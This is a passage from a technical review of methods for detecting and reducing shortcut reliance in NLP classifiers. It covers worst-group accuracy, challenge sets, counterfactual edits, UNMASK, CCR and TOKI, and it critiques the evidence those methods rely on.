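If a classifier relies on "Spielberg", it should make more mistakes on bad reviews of his films, and its worst-group accuracy should be low. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT on CivilComments-WILDS, a set of about 269,000 online comments labeled for toxicity and marked for eight identities, such as Christian, Black or female. Accuracy was 92.6% overall but 59.0% in the worst of the 16 groups, each of which combines a toxicity label with an identity.

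A shortcut is only one possible reason for this large gap. The comments in one group may be harder to judge, or their labels less reliable. Here the worst group was toxic comments that mention Christians. A classifier that associated religious words with toxicity would do well on that group, and the edits described below suggest that BERT tended to do this. Its low score there more likely means that it missed toxic comments in general.

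Worst-group accuracy can also change just because errors move between groups. Ravuru and Srivastava retrained BERT with a product of experts, which pairs the classifier with a small model that receives only the suspected cues, so that the classifier gains less from learning them. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with cues from UNMASK and 69.3% with a simple list of the ten words most associated with a label. The average over all 16 groups barely changed, from 77.7% before retraining to 77.6% with the UNMASK cues and 78.1% with the word list.

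Accuracy measured on a small group is noisy. In MultiNLI, an inference dataset in which negation words tend to appear in contradiction pairs, BERT did worst on neutral pairs with a negation word. The test set has only 87 of these pairs. BERT got 62.1% of them right, and the group's size alone gives that figure a 95% margin of error of about ±10 percentage points.

A challenge set collects texts on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019, targets word overlap in natural language inference. For example, "The lawyer thanked the actor" shares every word with "The actor thanked the lawyer" but does not follow from it. BERT was right more than 97% of the time when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% of the time on the three types of pair where it did not. Its overall accuracy was 52.4%, which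 on its own could be mistaken for guessing.

Such one-sided errors are good evidence that BERT responds to overlap on these pairs, but they don't show how much overlap matters on ordinary pairs. A classifier that can't determine who thanked whom may use overlap only when it has no better cue. The result also varies between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 percentage points around the 9.5%.

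Comparing error rates is a permissive test of reliance. Ravuru and Srivastava tested ten suspected cues in MultiNLI. For each cue, they took the texts whose correct label was not the one associated with the cue, and compared how often the classifier wrongly gave the cue's label with the cue present and with it absent. By this test, both BERT and RoBERTa appeared to rely on all ten cues, but editing the texts later confirmed only nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

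### Inputs with only the suspected cue

In natural language inference, the hypothesis (the second sentence) should not be enough to predict the label without the premise (the first). If a classifier trained only on hypotheses does better than guessing, the dataset contains a shortcut, but a classifier trained on full pairs might not use it. "Partial-Input Baselines Show That NLI Models Can Ignore Context, but They Don't" (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) makes this point.

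Likewise, a correlation in the data does not show that a model uses it. Ravuru and Srivastava report an odds ratio of 2.86 between "never" and contradiction in MultiNLI, though their results give this figure for a list of 21 negation words that includes "never". About 53% of the pairs with such a word in the hypothesis are contradictions, compared with about 28% of the pairs without one, which gives an odds ratio of (0.53/0.47)/(0.28/0.72), or about 2.9. This ratio describes the dataset and would be the same if BERT had learned nothing from it.

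Testing the finished classifier on the cue with little other text comes closer to measuring reliance. Suppose it gives "A film from Spielberg" a 0.80 probability of being positive. The classifier could be using the name as a shortcut, or it may default to positive when given a fragment unlike its training texts. If "A film from Okafor" gets 0.74, the choice of name accounts for only 0.06 of the probability.

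A model may respond strongly to a cue on its own but not in full reviews, as with the "or" model from the earlier example. A cue that has no effect alone may also matter when combined with other words, as with the "and" model. Word overlap can't be tested in isolation because it exists only between two complete sentences.

### Paired edits

For a paired test, the tester makes a counterfactual edit to each of n texts and runs the classifier on both versions. Let p(k | x) be the probability of label k for text x, and let x′ be the edited text. The change for pair i and its average are

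dᵢ = p(k | xᵢ′) − p(k | xᵢ) and d̄ = (1/n) Σ dᵢ.

A 95% confidence interval for the mean change, d̄, is d̄ ± t · s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of the changes, n is the number of pairs, and t comes from Student's distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. For five pairs, t is 2.776.

The figures below are invented. Each of the five reviews is favourable and mentions Spielberg. One edit replaces his name with an unknown director's, and the other replaces the praise with its opposite. The table gives the probability of a positive label.

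| Review | Original | Name replaced | Change | Praise reversed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.88 | −0.04 | 0.15 | −0.77 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.60 | −0.11 | 0.22 | −0.49 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.38 | −0.17 | 0.31 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.62 | −0.35 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.27 | −0.07 | 0.09 | −0.25 |
| Average | | | −0.08 | | −0.42 |

For the name, s is 0.0624, so the margin is 2.776 × 0.0624/√5 = 0.078 and the interval runs from −0.158 to −0.002. The classifier probably relies on the name, though five pairs leave the size of the effect very uncertain. For the praise, s is 0.22 and the interval runs from −0.69 to −0.15.

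Changing the name should not affect the output, while reversing the praise should change it enough to reach the new correct label. Both edits are necessary because a classifier that gives every text the same output would pass the test on the name, and one that reacts strongly to any change would pass the test on the praise. Review 4 is still classified as positive at 0.62 after its praise is reversed, so the tester should check whether the edited text contains other praise before concluding that the classifier is at fault.

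A tester should conclude that the classifier ignores a word only if the whole interval lies within a margin fixed in advance, such as 0.03 either side of zero. Just including zero isn't enough, since a small sample can produce an interval that does so even when the classifier relies on the word. The tester should also report the mean absolute change, since increases and decreases can cancel out in the average.

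As in attribution, effects measured in probability can look small when the probability is near 0 or 1. The name's effect on the probability is four times as large in review 1 as in review 4, but its effect on the log odds is only 1.5 times as large (−0.45 versus −0.30).

### Edits that change more than the cue

Replacing a name may also change the text's length and the rarity of its words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call every such edit a compound treatment and argue for comparing it with harmless edits. The language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and 14.1% of the time when they only paraphrased a sentence.

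The harmless edits have to be about as large as the targeted ones. On one triage question, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers when paraphrases replaced 5% of the tokens, and 14% when they replaced 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore match each paraphrase to the size of the targeted edit, subtract the change the paraphrase causes from the change the targeted edit causes, and run a paired t-test on the differences. When they applied this method to an earlier study of gender and writing style in medical questions, only 5 of 120 tests found an effect beyond that of paraphrasing.

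Some effects remain after applying the control. In short biographies, changing the gender to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log odds of "professor" over "nurse" by about 0.5. But the answers flipped only 0.7 percentage points more often than after a paraphrase, so counting flips would have shown almost no effect.

These experiments used prompted language models, and a fine-tuned classifier may react less to rewording. Paraphrases can also alter the meaning slightly, so the targeted edit has to change the probabilities more to show an effect. Still, if paraphrases that keep "Spielberg" also lowered the probabilities in the invented example by 0.08 on average, the example would not show that the name has an effect.

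Language models make a more systematic error when they write the edits, because they also clean up other parts of the text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show this in *RATE* with reward models, which score language models' responses. The researchers added typos to film reviews that begin with a vowel, then had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews to begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and in one case the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, as if the reward model penalized opening vowels.

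Their remedy is to rewrite twice. GPT-4o turned the corrected review back into one that begins with a vowel, and its score was again −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives an effect of zero. For an attribute W with values 0 and 1, a score R, and a text y that has the attribute, the estimate is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)),

where Re(y, w) is a rewrite of y that sets W to w.

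The correction works if the unwanted changes are similar in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to W's effect. Reber and colleagues also tried it on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, with review length as W. As they raised the share of long reviews in the sample that were positive, the estimate from single rewrites drifted slightly below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites did not change.

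When a language model rewrites the text to change one feature, *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) proposes telling it which other features to hold fixed. These should include confounders, which influence both the edited feature and the output. Features through which the edited feature affects the output should also be held fixed, because this report defines reliance as a direct effect. A tester who wants the total effect should let them change.

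### UNMASK on MultiNLI

UNMASK automates both the search for cues and the edits. GPT-4o read 5,000 training examples in batches of 40, without their labels, and proposed up to five surface patterns per batch. Each pattern came with a rule, a line of Python that returns true or false for any text. Qwen3-32B, a language model from a different developer, checked the rules against the examples, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty ones. After this step and the removal of duplicates, 172 of the 625 proposals remained.

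Ravuru and Srivastava then used Fisher's exact test, corrected for the number of tests, to check each rule's association with each label, and required an odds ratio of at least 1.5. A cue had to pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples. From the cues that did, they took the ten with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and precision.

For each cue, GPT-4o edited training examples to remove the cue without changing the correct label. The rule checked that the cue was gone, and Qwen3-32B labelled the edited text without being given the intended label. A cue counted as confirmed if the edits lowered the probability of its associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average, with p below 0.01.

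Keeping the label fixed avoids the problem that Joshi and colleagues saw in simply removing "not". If the two sentences still contradict each other after the edit, a drop in the classifier's predicted probability of contradiction suggests that it relies on a shortcut.

The table gives the average change in percentage points and the number of distinct pairs. For the three cues confirmed only on BERT, the changes must be BERT's, since RoBERTa's were below 3 points. "Entailment" means the hypothesis follows from the premise.

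| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Change | Pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| More than half the words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
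| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | 75 | Yes | No |
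| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | 27 | No | No |

The cue with the highest odds ratio is the only one that neither model's edits confirmed. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that correlation doesn't guarantee use. But the cue's average change of −7.4 points is larger than the changes for two of the confirmed cues. With only 27 pairs, the interval runs from about −17 to +2 points, so BERT may well rely on this cue. The preprint acknowledges that the test had low power.

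The nine confirmed cues also represent fewer than nine distinct shortcuts, since three measure word overlap, five involve negation or absolute words, and one measures length. When several cues occurred in the same text, GPT-4o removed them together, and the whole drop counted toward each cue. A pair with "there is" in the premise and "no" in the hypothesis also matches the general negation rule, so its change may be due to the negation alone.

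### Toxicity, sentiment and retraining

On CivilComments, the edits confirmed all ten cues for both models. For BERT, they lowered the probability of a toxic label by 24 to 67 points in the reported run. Six of the cues contain identity words and cover six of the eight marked identities, although GPT-4o was not given those marks. The effect was −43 points for religious keywords and −52 points for a list of ethnic and religious names. These figures again come from joint removal, so an insult in the same comment can inflate the effect measured for a group's name.

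The largest drop, 67 points, came from derogatory words such as "idiot" and "stupid". These words bear directly on whether a comment is toxic, so by the definition used here they are causal, not spurious, even though a rule can detect them. The edits may still show that BERT relies on them too mechanically.

For sentiment, UNMASK picked out candidate cues such as "excellent" and "stupid". The edits confirmed none of the five cues that had enough examples in SST-2 and none of the eight in IMDB. The average changes were −0.3 and −0.7 points, with BERT trained once on each dataset. Ravuru and Srivastava regard this as the correct result because sentiment words express what the task measures.

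This result is correct for shortcuts, but it doesn't show that BERT ignores these words, contrary to what one passage in the preprint suggests. The edits had to keep the label, so a review that loses "excellent" but still reads as praise should still get a positive prediction, particularly on IMDB, where reviews average 231 tokens. Erasing the directions in BERT's internal representation that correspond to the IMDB cues lowered its accuracy from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure probably removed information about more than the listed words, but BERT clearly depends on information of this kind. A proper test of this reliance would replace "excellent" with its opposite and reverse the label.

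Ravuru and Srivastava also used the rules to sort training texts into groups for retraining. The table gives the best result on each test. Deep Feature Reweighting retrains only the last layer, on groups of equal size.

| Test | Model | Ordinary training | After retraining | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS accuracy | BERT | 52.4% | 65.0% | Weighted product of experts |
| HANS accuracy | RoBERTa | 74.5% | 78.6% | Weighted product of experts |
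| CivilComments worst group | BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% | Deep Feature Reweighting |
| CivilComments worst group | RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% | Deep Feature Reweighting |

The CivilComments results match the 70.1% that earlier researchers reached with hand-labelled groups, and took less work. No method was best on both tasks, and choosing the best of several by their test scores inflates the figures. Retrained BERT still got only 19% of HANS pairs right when the hypothesis was an unbroken stretch of the premise but did not follow from it.

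Confirming the cues by editing the text contributed little to these gains. On CivilComments, leaving out the one cue that failed a stricter test raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 71.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs, and did not improve RoBERTa's.

Which retraining method looks better also depends on whether it is judged by the edits or by the challenge set. When Ravuru and Srivastava fine-tuned all of BERT on the balanced groups, the effects of the edits fell by 62% and HANS accuracy rose by 4 points. With an unweighted product of experts, the effects fell by 52% and HANS accuracy rose by 11 points. One possible reason is that a less confident model's probabilities change less after an edit, even if the model relies on the cues as much as before.

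### Errors, interactions and missing cues

Qwen3-32B, the language model that judges the edits, makes mistakes. It matched the majority of annotators 80.3% of the time on inference examples chosen because people disagree about them, and it does better on ordinary examples. One person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the label. Five of the six that didn't were among the 50 edits from MultiNLI.

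Errors in 10% of pairs can still matter. If an edit turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, the classifier should lower the probability of contradiction. If this happens in one pair out of ten and the probability falls by 70 points each time, these errors alone change the average by −7 points, about the size of most contradiction effects in the table. However, the checker described the errors as subtle drifts toward neutral and found none under a more lenient standard.

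The choice of texts could push the averages in the same direction. BERT had trained on the texts that GPT-4o edited, so its confidence in their labels was probably high, and almost any rewording could lower it. Ravuru and Srivastava tested the drops against zero and did not compare them with drops from matched paraphrases, which would measure this effect.

RoBERTa is a partial control because it was trained on the same data as BERT and given the same edited texts. If label errors or lost familiarity caused the drops, RoBERTa's output should have dropped too. For the cue with "no" or "none" in the hypothesis, RoBERTa's output hardly changed (p = 0.91). BERT's response to those pairs is therefore stronger evidence of a shortcut than the responses the two models share.

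A rule can also fail to detect a feature that remains after an edit. In one published example, GPT-4o changed "neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples may" to "Hindu and Buddhist temples cannot", and "no one knows" to "unknown". The edited text still contains negation, but it no longer matches the negation rule, which lists "can't" but omits "cannot". If BERT responds to negation in general, a test based on such an edit underestimates BERT's reliance on it.

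To separate the effects of two cues that occur together, the tester needs four versions of each text: one with both cues, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with neither. If the classifier's outputs for these are f₁₁, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₀₀, then f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀ measures the interaction. This is the pair score that distinguished the "or", "average" and "and" models. On CivilComments, interjections had an effect of −24 points on BERT when GPT-4o removed them along with other cues, but no clear effect when removed alone (p = 0.068). Ten cues would need 1,024 versions of each text, so the tester has to pick the most likely combinations.

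Edits can only test cues that someone has proposed. UNMASK's rules cannot express a topic or a writing style, and a failure to find cues is hard to interpret. In one part of a benchmark for reward models, none of 95 proposed patterns passed the statistical screening, and Ravuru and Srivastava say they can't tell whether there were any cues to find. The overlap and negation shortcuts in MultiNLI are also well known, and GPT-4o's training data very likely included descriptions of them, so its success there is weak evidence that it would find an unknown shortcut in a new dataset.

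### When an effect on the output indicates a cause in the world

A paired edit shows what causes the classifier's output, but not what causes the label in the world. If a model predicts drownings from ice-cream sales, changing the sales figure will change its prediction, even though ice-cream sales don't cause drownings. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that built CPNS, work out when a feature that affects a model's output also affects the real-world outcome.

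They set one feature to 1 and to 0 for every example, keep the other features as they are, and average the difference in the model's output. In their main theorem, this average is nonzero exactly when the feature is a direct cause of the label, under four conditions:

1. The statistical dependences in the data reflect the causal structure, with no effects that cancel out. Eisenstein's balanced restaurant verdicts, with "wasn't", violate this.
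2. The model reproduces the true probability of the label for every combination of features.
3. The data include every relevant variable.
4. None of the features is an effect of the label.

The conditions are most plausible when annotators read a text and choose a label from it, because everything they respond to is then in the text. The conditions fail for star ratings, where the reviewer's opinion causes both the words and the rating.

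If a relevant variable is missing but the data contain a cause or an effect of it, a nonzero average can still indicate a cause, with some false positives. If the data contain neither, a nonzero average can't be interpreted causally. In simulations with no missing variables, Cheng and colleagues found that the features with nonzero averages matched the true direct causes almost completely. Agreement fell to between 69% and 86% when causes were missing and the data contained no cause or effect of them. All their tests used simulated tabular data, not text.

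The second condition is hard to meet when a classifier uses a shortcut. If a classifier reproduced the true probabilities of annotators' labels, and the annotators ignored directors, changing "Spielberg" would not affect its output. A classifier that responds to the name does not match those probabilities, so its response does not show that the name causes the label. High accuracy does not guarantee that the condition holds. On simulated car-insurance data, a logistic regression and a random forest both had an accuracy of 98.6%. The six features with the largest effects in the regression were all direct causes of the claim cost, but the feature with the fourth-largest effect in the random forest was accident severity, which was not a direct cause.

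## Judging published claims of trustworthiness

When researchers call a classifier or a prediction trustworthy, they usually cite attributions, accuracy figures, human judgements or a mixture of these. The strength of this evidence depends on how they sorted words into causal and non-causal, what they measured, and whether the result could have contradicted their claim.

### The Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier

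Zhou and Zhu built the Causally Calibrated Robust Classifier, or CCR, on BERT. They first train BERT in the ordinary way, but add a penalty on the covariance between its internal features, the 128 or 150 numbers that feed its last layer. The penalty should keep causal and spurious information in different features. They then freeze the rest of the network and retrain only the last layer, which gives each internal feature a weight for each label. Earlier researchers had found that ordinary training produces good internal representations of both causal and spurious information. If so, reweighting the existing features is enough to correct a classifier that relies on a shortcut.

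Two changes to the loss are supposed to sort the words in this training, so that nobody has to do it by hand. One gives extra weight to the training texts that the first-stage model got wrong, in inverse proportion to how common they are. If 48% of all training texts are positive ones that the model got right and 2% are positive ones that it got wrong, each text in the second group counts 24 times as much as one in the first. Shortcuts often point to the wrong label in the texts that the model got wrong, so the extra weight works against shortcuts even when nobody has identified them.

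The other change is the necessity-and-sufficiency term. For internal feature j, the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the chance that the text would have the correct label with the feature and a different label without it. Zhou and Zhu can't observe this directly, so they maximise a lower bound Bⱼ. Let p be the classifier's probability for the correct label, and qⱼ the same probability after feature j has been set to zero. With h features and a text of weight w, the loss for that text is

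w · [−ln p − (λ/h) Σⱼ ln Bⱼ].

### The printed bound

Tian and Pearl give the lower bound as Bⱼ = max(0, p − qⱼ), provided that p and qⱼ are the true probabilities of the label with and without the feature. The more the label's probability falls without the feature, the higher the bound. Zhou and Zhu cite a version of this theorem from Pearl's book *Causality*, but what they print is

max(0, p − (1 − qⱼ)).

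They subtract the probability that the label would change without the feature, but the theorem subtracts the probability that it would stay the same.

This reverses the ranking of features. Suppose p is 0.9, and removing feature A lowers it to 0.3 while removing feature B lowers it only to 0.88. The theorem's bound is 0.6 for A and 0.02 for B. The printed bound is 0.2 for A and 0.78 for B, although the classifier hardly needs B. The printed bound also isn't a valid lower bound, because Tian and Pearl show that PNS cannot exceed 1 − qⱼ, which is 0.12 for B.

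This may be only a misprint. Zhou and Zhu have published their code, so anyone who wants to rely on the method can check which formula produced the results.

Even with the formula corrected, the term rewards every internal feature, which is a second problem. In an invented example, a classifier has one causal and one spurious feature, which together add 3 to the log odds of the correct label. The table gives the average of −ln Bⱼ, which training is meant to minimize.

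| Causal feature adds | Spurious feature adds | Penalty with the theorem's bound | Penalty with the printed bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | Infinite | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.33 | 0.34 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.00 | 0.26 |

With either formula, the penalty is lowest when the classifier relies equally on both features. With the theorem's bound, a classifier that ignores the spurious feature has Bⱼ = 0 for it, and the logarithm of zero makes the penalty infinite. Any working program therefore has to replace the zero with another value. The printed version could still make a classifier more robust, because it favours one that stays confident when it loses any one feature, but it doesn't pick out the causal features.

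*Towards Trustworthy Explanation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the same probability in a way that allows selection. One network selects words, and a second classifies the text from those words alone. The method takes the geometric mean of the necessity-and-sufficiency values over only the selected words, so the first network can raise the mean by dropping a word with a low value. CCR takes the product over all internal features and cannot drop any. If CCR learns to prefer causal features, the reweighting is a more likely reason than the product.

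Zhou and Zhu's own comparison of the components doesn't settle this. They used Yelp reviews that a language model had rewritten in the style of Shakespeare or Hemingway, with Shakespeare's style mostly on favourable reviews. Adding the necessity-and-sufficiency term to the covariance penalty raised worst-group accuracy from 0.866 to 0.870, and adding it to the penalty and reweighting together raised it from 0.870 to 0.887. These figures match 200, 201 and 205 correct answers in a group of 231 reviews. If the group was that size, the term added one correct answer in the first comparison and four in the second. Each result came from a single training run.

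### The beer reviews

The SHAP evidence for CCR comes from 200 of the beer reviews described earlier, in which the comment on appearance or aroma counts as spurious text. The table gives the mean absolute SHAP value on that text for each label, and the worst-group accuracy on the full test set. JTT ("just train twice") trains a second model with extra weight on the examples the first one got wrong. AFR ("automatic feature reweighting") is similar but retrains only the last layer.

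| Method | SHAP, low rating | SHAP, high rating | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.00163 | 0.00154 | 0.900 |
| JTT | 0.00310 | 0.00254 | 0.900 |
| AFR | 0.00147 | 0.00147 | 0.920 |
| CCR | 0.000185 | 0.000185 | 0.930 |

Calling the whole comment spurious is reasonable here, because what someone writes about a beer's colour has no bearing on its palate rating. But doing so groups two possible shortcuts together. The dataset's makers planted one by linking the comment's topic to the rating. The other occurs naturally. As Zhang and colleagues point out, reviewers' comments on aroma and palate are highly correlated, so a classifier could also use whether the comment is favourable. A single average can't show which of the two shortcuts CCR stopped using.

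The evidence has one strength. The training did not use SHAP, so the low SHAP values are not simply the result of training the model to produce them.

But part of the fall may come from a change in the scale of the output. With two labels, the probabilities add up to 1, so a word's SHAP value for one label is the negative of its value for the other, and the mean absolute values for the two labels must be equal. They are equal for AFR and CCR but not for ordinary training or JTT. If the columns refer to the classifier's two outputs, the scores for ordinary training probably explain logits, which have no fixed scale. Zhou and Zhu report neither attribution shares nor scores for the palate comments, so a change of scale remains possible.

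Worst-group accuracy is independent of SHAP, but the row for JTT shows that the two agree only loosely. The gain for CCR is also small. The rarest combination of rating and comment has only 65 training texts, and in a test group of that size, 3 percentage points would be about two reviews.

CCR's better results are on datasets for which Zhou and Zhu report no SHAP values. Worst-group accuracy rose from 0.574 to 0.707 on CivilComments and from 0.679 to 0.752 on MultiNLI, while overall accuracy fell by 2.6 and 1.7 points. JTT reached 0.693 on CivilComments and AFR reached 0.734 on MultiNLI, so most of the gain does not require the necessity-and-sufficiency term. CCR probably relies less on these shortcuts than an ordinary classifier does, but the figures do not establish that reliance fell to about a ninth on the beer reviews, or that the new term reduced it.

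A handful of further results would settle most of this:

- SHAP values for the palate comments in the same 200 reviews, with the average size of the log odds for each classifier.
- Paired edits that replace a comment on appearance with an equally favourable one on aroma, compared with edits that replace it with another comment on appearance.
- Edits that reverse the palate comment, to confirm that CCR still responds to the text that should decide the rating.
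- Ten or more seeds for ordinary training, for CCR, and for CCR without the necessity-and-sufficiency term.
- A run with the theorem's bound, if the published results used the printed one.

Zhou and Zhu could finish each experiment within a day on one graphics processor, so none of these would be expensive.

### TOKI's verdicts on single predictions

Tung, Cho and colleagues make a narrower claim in *Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (2024). Their program TOKI, presented at the software-engineering conference FSE in 2025, judges one prediction at a time. They call a prediction trustworthy if it is correct and the words that contributed most to it are related in meaning to the predicted label. They also say that many trustworthy predictions do not make the whole model trustworthy.

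Tung and colleagues open with a negative Amazon review that BERT classified correctly and with high confidence. LIME gave the highest scores to "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When they removed some of these words, BERT classified the review as positive, although the text still criticized the book as too slow. When they added "back", "through" and "anything" to a positive review, BERT classified it as negative. This is good evidence of a shortcut because it comes from changing the text. But TOKI automates only the earlier step, where a person looks at the highlighted words and finds them odd.

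It first builds a list of keywords for each label:

1. TOKI runs an attribution method such as LIME on training texts that the classifier labels correctly, and collects the top words for each label.
2. It converts the words to embeddings and groups those with similar meanings.
3. It keeps the groups whose average embedding is close enough to the name of the label. Their words become the keywords, and the rest become non-keywords.

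TOKI decides how close two words must be by comparing about 32,000 pairs of synonyms with as many random pairs. For a new prediction, it finds each top word's nearest neighbour among the collected words and counts the word as related if that neighbour is a keyword. It labels the prediction trustworthy if the related words' total score is at least as high as that of the unrelated words. It combines votes from six embedding methods on each word, because any one of them may have picked up odd associations from its training data.

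Suppose LIME gives "wonderful" 0.30, "moving" 0.08, "Spielberg" 0.25 and "film" 0.10 in a positive review. If only the first two count as related, their total of 0.38 exceeds the other two words' 0.35, so the rule classes the prediction as trustworthy, even though "Spielberg" contributes nearly as much as "wonderful". Because the rule only compares the two totals, a prediction can pass even when the classifier relies on a shortcut.

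Relatedness in meaning is also a poor guide to whether a word helps determine the label. "Not" is unrelated to "positive" but can decide whether a review is positive. In hate-speech detection, TOKI might make the opposite error. The names of persecuted groups often appear near words about hatred, so their embeddings may be close to that of the label's name. TOKI might then approve a classifier's reliance on those names, which is the shortcut a developer worries about most.

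### Agreement with people who saw the heat-map

Tung and colleagues tested TOKI on about 8,000 correct predictions with trustworthiness labels from five sources. They compared it with a simple rule that labels a prediction trustworthy if its confidence is at least 0.9. The table adds an even simpler rule that labels every prediction trustworthy. TOKI used LIME in all five cases.

| Source of the labels | Predictions | Accuracy, always "trustworthy" | Accuracy, confidence rule | Accuracy, TOKI | Untrustworthy predictions TOKI caught |
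|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews and newsgroup posts | 358 | 0.869 | 0.771 | 0.930 | 64% |
| Mental-health posts | 1,945 | 0.620 | 0.615 | 0.878 | 78% |
| Hate speech | 3,306 | 0.908 | 0.640 | 0.933 | 66% |
| Software issue reports | 2,232 | 0.980 | 0.944 | 0.958 | 69% |
| New set by Tung and colleagues | 245 | 0.922 | 0.861 | 0.922 | 74% |

According to the abstract, TOKI's accuracy is 142% higher than that of the confidence rule. In the table, the largest advantage is 46%, on hate speech. On the mental-health posts, TOKI's accuracy is about 143% of the confidence rule's, so "142% higher than" may be a mistake for "142% of".

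On two of the five sets, always answering "trustworthy" does as well as TOKI or better, because so few predictions are untrustworthy. But that rule would catch none of the untrustworthy predictions, while TOKI catches between 64% and 78% of them. TOKI's warnings are more reliable on some sets than on others. Only 45 of the 2,232 predictions about software issues are untrustworthy. TOKI finds about 31 of them and wrongly flags about 81 others, so roughly seven in ten of its warnings are false alarms. On the mental-health posts, about nine in ten warnings are correct.

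Where the labels came from matters more. For the film reviews and newsgroup posts, crowdworkers saw each text with its top words highlighted and guessed the classifier's output. The prediction counted as trustworthy if they guessed correctly and confidently. For the hate speech and mental-health posts, a prediction counted as trustworthy if at least half of its top words were in a human rationale. For the software issues, researchers had rated how clearly each explanation related to the prediction. For the new set, three annotators judged each prediction after seeing its LIME explanation.

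In all five cases the label describes the heat-map. If LIME misses a director's name that the classifier relies on, the annotators see a sensible list of words and approve, and so does TOKI, which uses the same list. Their agreement shows that TOKI can stand in for a person who reads heat-maps, which saves a lot of labour, but it doesn't show whether the classifier would change its answer if the name changed. Tung and colleagues noticed that their annotators often rejected predictions in which unrelated words had much higher scores, which is close to TOKI's rule. Both the annotators and TOKI could give excellent marks to a classifier trained to produce plausible heat-maps.

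Tung and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may be unfaithful, so they also ran TOKI with word deletion and with gradients. On the mental-health posts, its accuracy was 0.878 with LIME, 0.735 with word deletion and 0.539 with gradients, which shows how much the verdicts depend on the attribution method. But since the labels measure plausibility, the comparison can't show which method is the most faithful.

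The attack experiments come closer to independent evidence. Tung and colleagues used the collected words and their average scores to choose replacements that might change a prediction without changing the meaning of the text. In one review, replacing "banal" with "insipid" turned a negative prediction positive. On Amazon reviews, 36.2% of their attacks succeeded, compared with 18.7% for an established method that chooses synonyms by meaning alone. LIME's average scores therefore seem to carry some information about how these classifiers respond when a word is changed.

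That still does not test TOKI's verdicts. If the verdicts are informative, predictions that TOKI labels untrustworthy should change more often than the others when someone edits the unrelated words. Tung and colleagues report success rates for each dataset but do not split them by verdict. Making that comparison would require little beyond the experiments they have already run. Until someone does it, TOKI is best used for choosing which predictions to examine with edits.

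### LIME's simulated users

The practice of judging trust by explanations draws heavily on the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated users to test whether an explanation helps a user decide which predictions to trust. They trained several kinds of classifier on book and DVD reviews, then randomly labeled a quarter of the features untrustworthy. To determine the correct verdict for each prediction, they removed all the untrustworthy features from the review and ran the classifier again. If the prediction changed, they counted it as untrustworthy, and otherwise as trustworthy.

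The simulated user saw only an explanation that listed up to ten words. With LIME, the user subtracted the scores of the untrustworthy words and checked whether the linear approximation still gave the same label. For every classifier, verdicts based on LIME matched the correct verdicts better over 100 runs than verdicts based on any of the three alternatives.

This design is better than TOKI's in one respect. The correct verdict comes from changing the text and rerunning the classifier, so an explanation gets no credit for merely looking sensible. The untrustworthy features were also chosen at random, so the verdict didn't depend on anyone's view of which words ought to matter.

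The design also favours LIME. LIME fits its scores to the classifier's outputs on texts with words removed, and the test also removes words. Two of the alternatives, a greedy search and a random choice of words, give no scores to subtract, so the simulated user rejected a prediction if even one untrustworthy word appeared in the explanation. A random list of ten words has only about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of avoiding all the untrustworthy ones, so the user with random explanations would reject about 94% of predictions, whatever the classifier did. The comparison with the third alternative, a gradient-based method, is fairer.

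The verdict is also coarse, because it depends only on whether the label changes. A prediction that falls from 0.95 to 0.55 after the removal counts as trustworthy, while one that falls from 0.51 to 0.49 does not. Most importantly, the simulated users knew exactly which features to distrust, whereas a real user has to work out that "Spielberg" is one of them.

### Three kinds of trust

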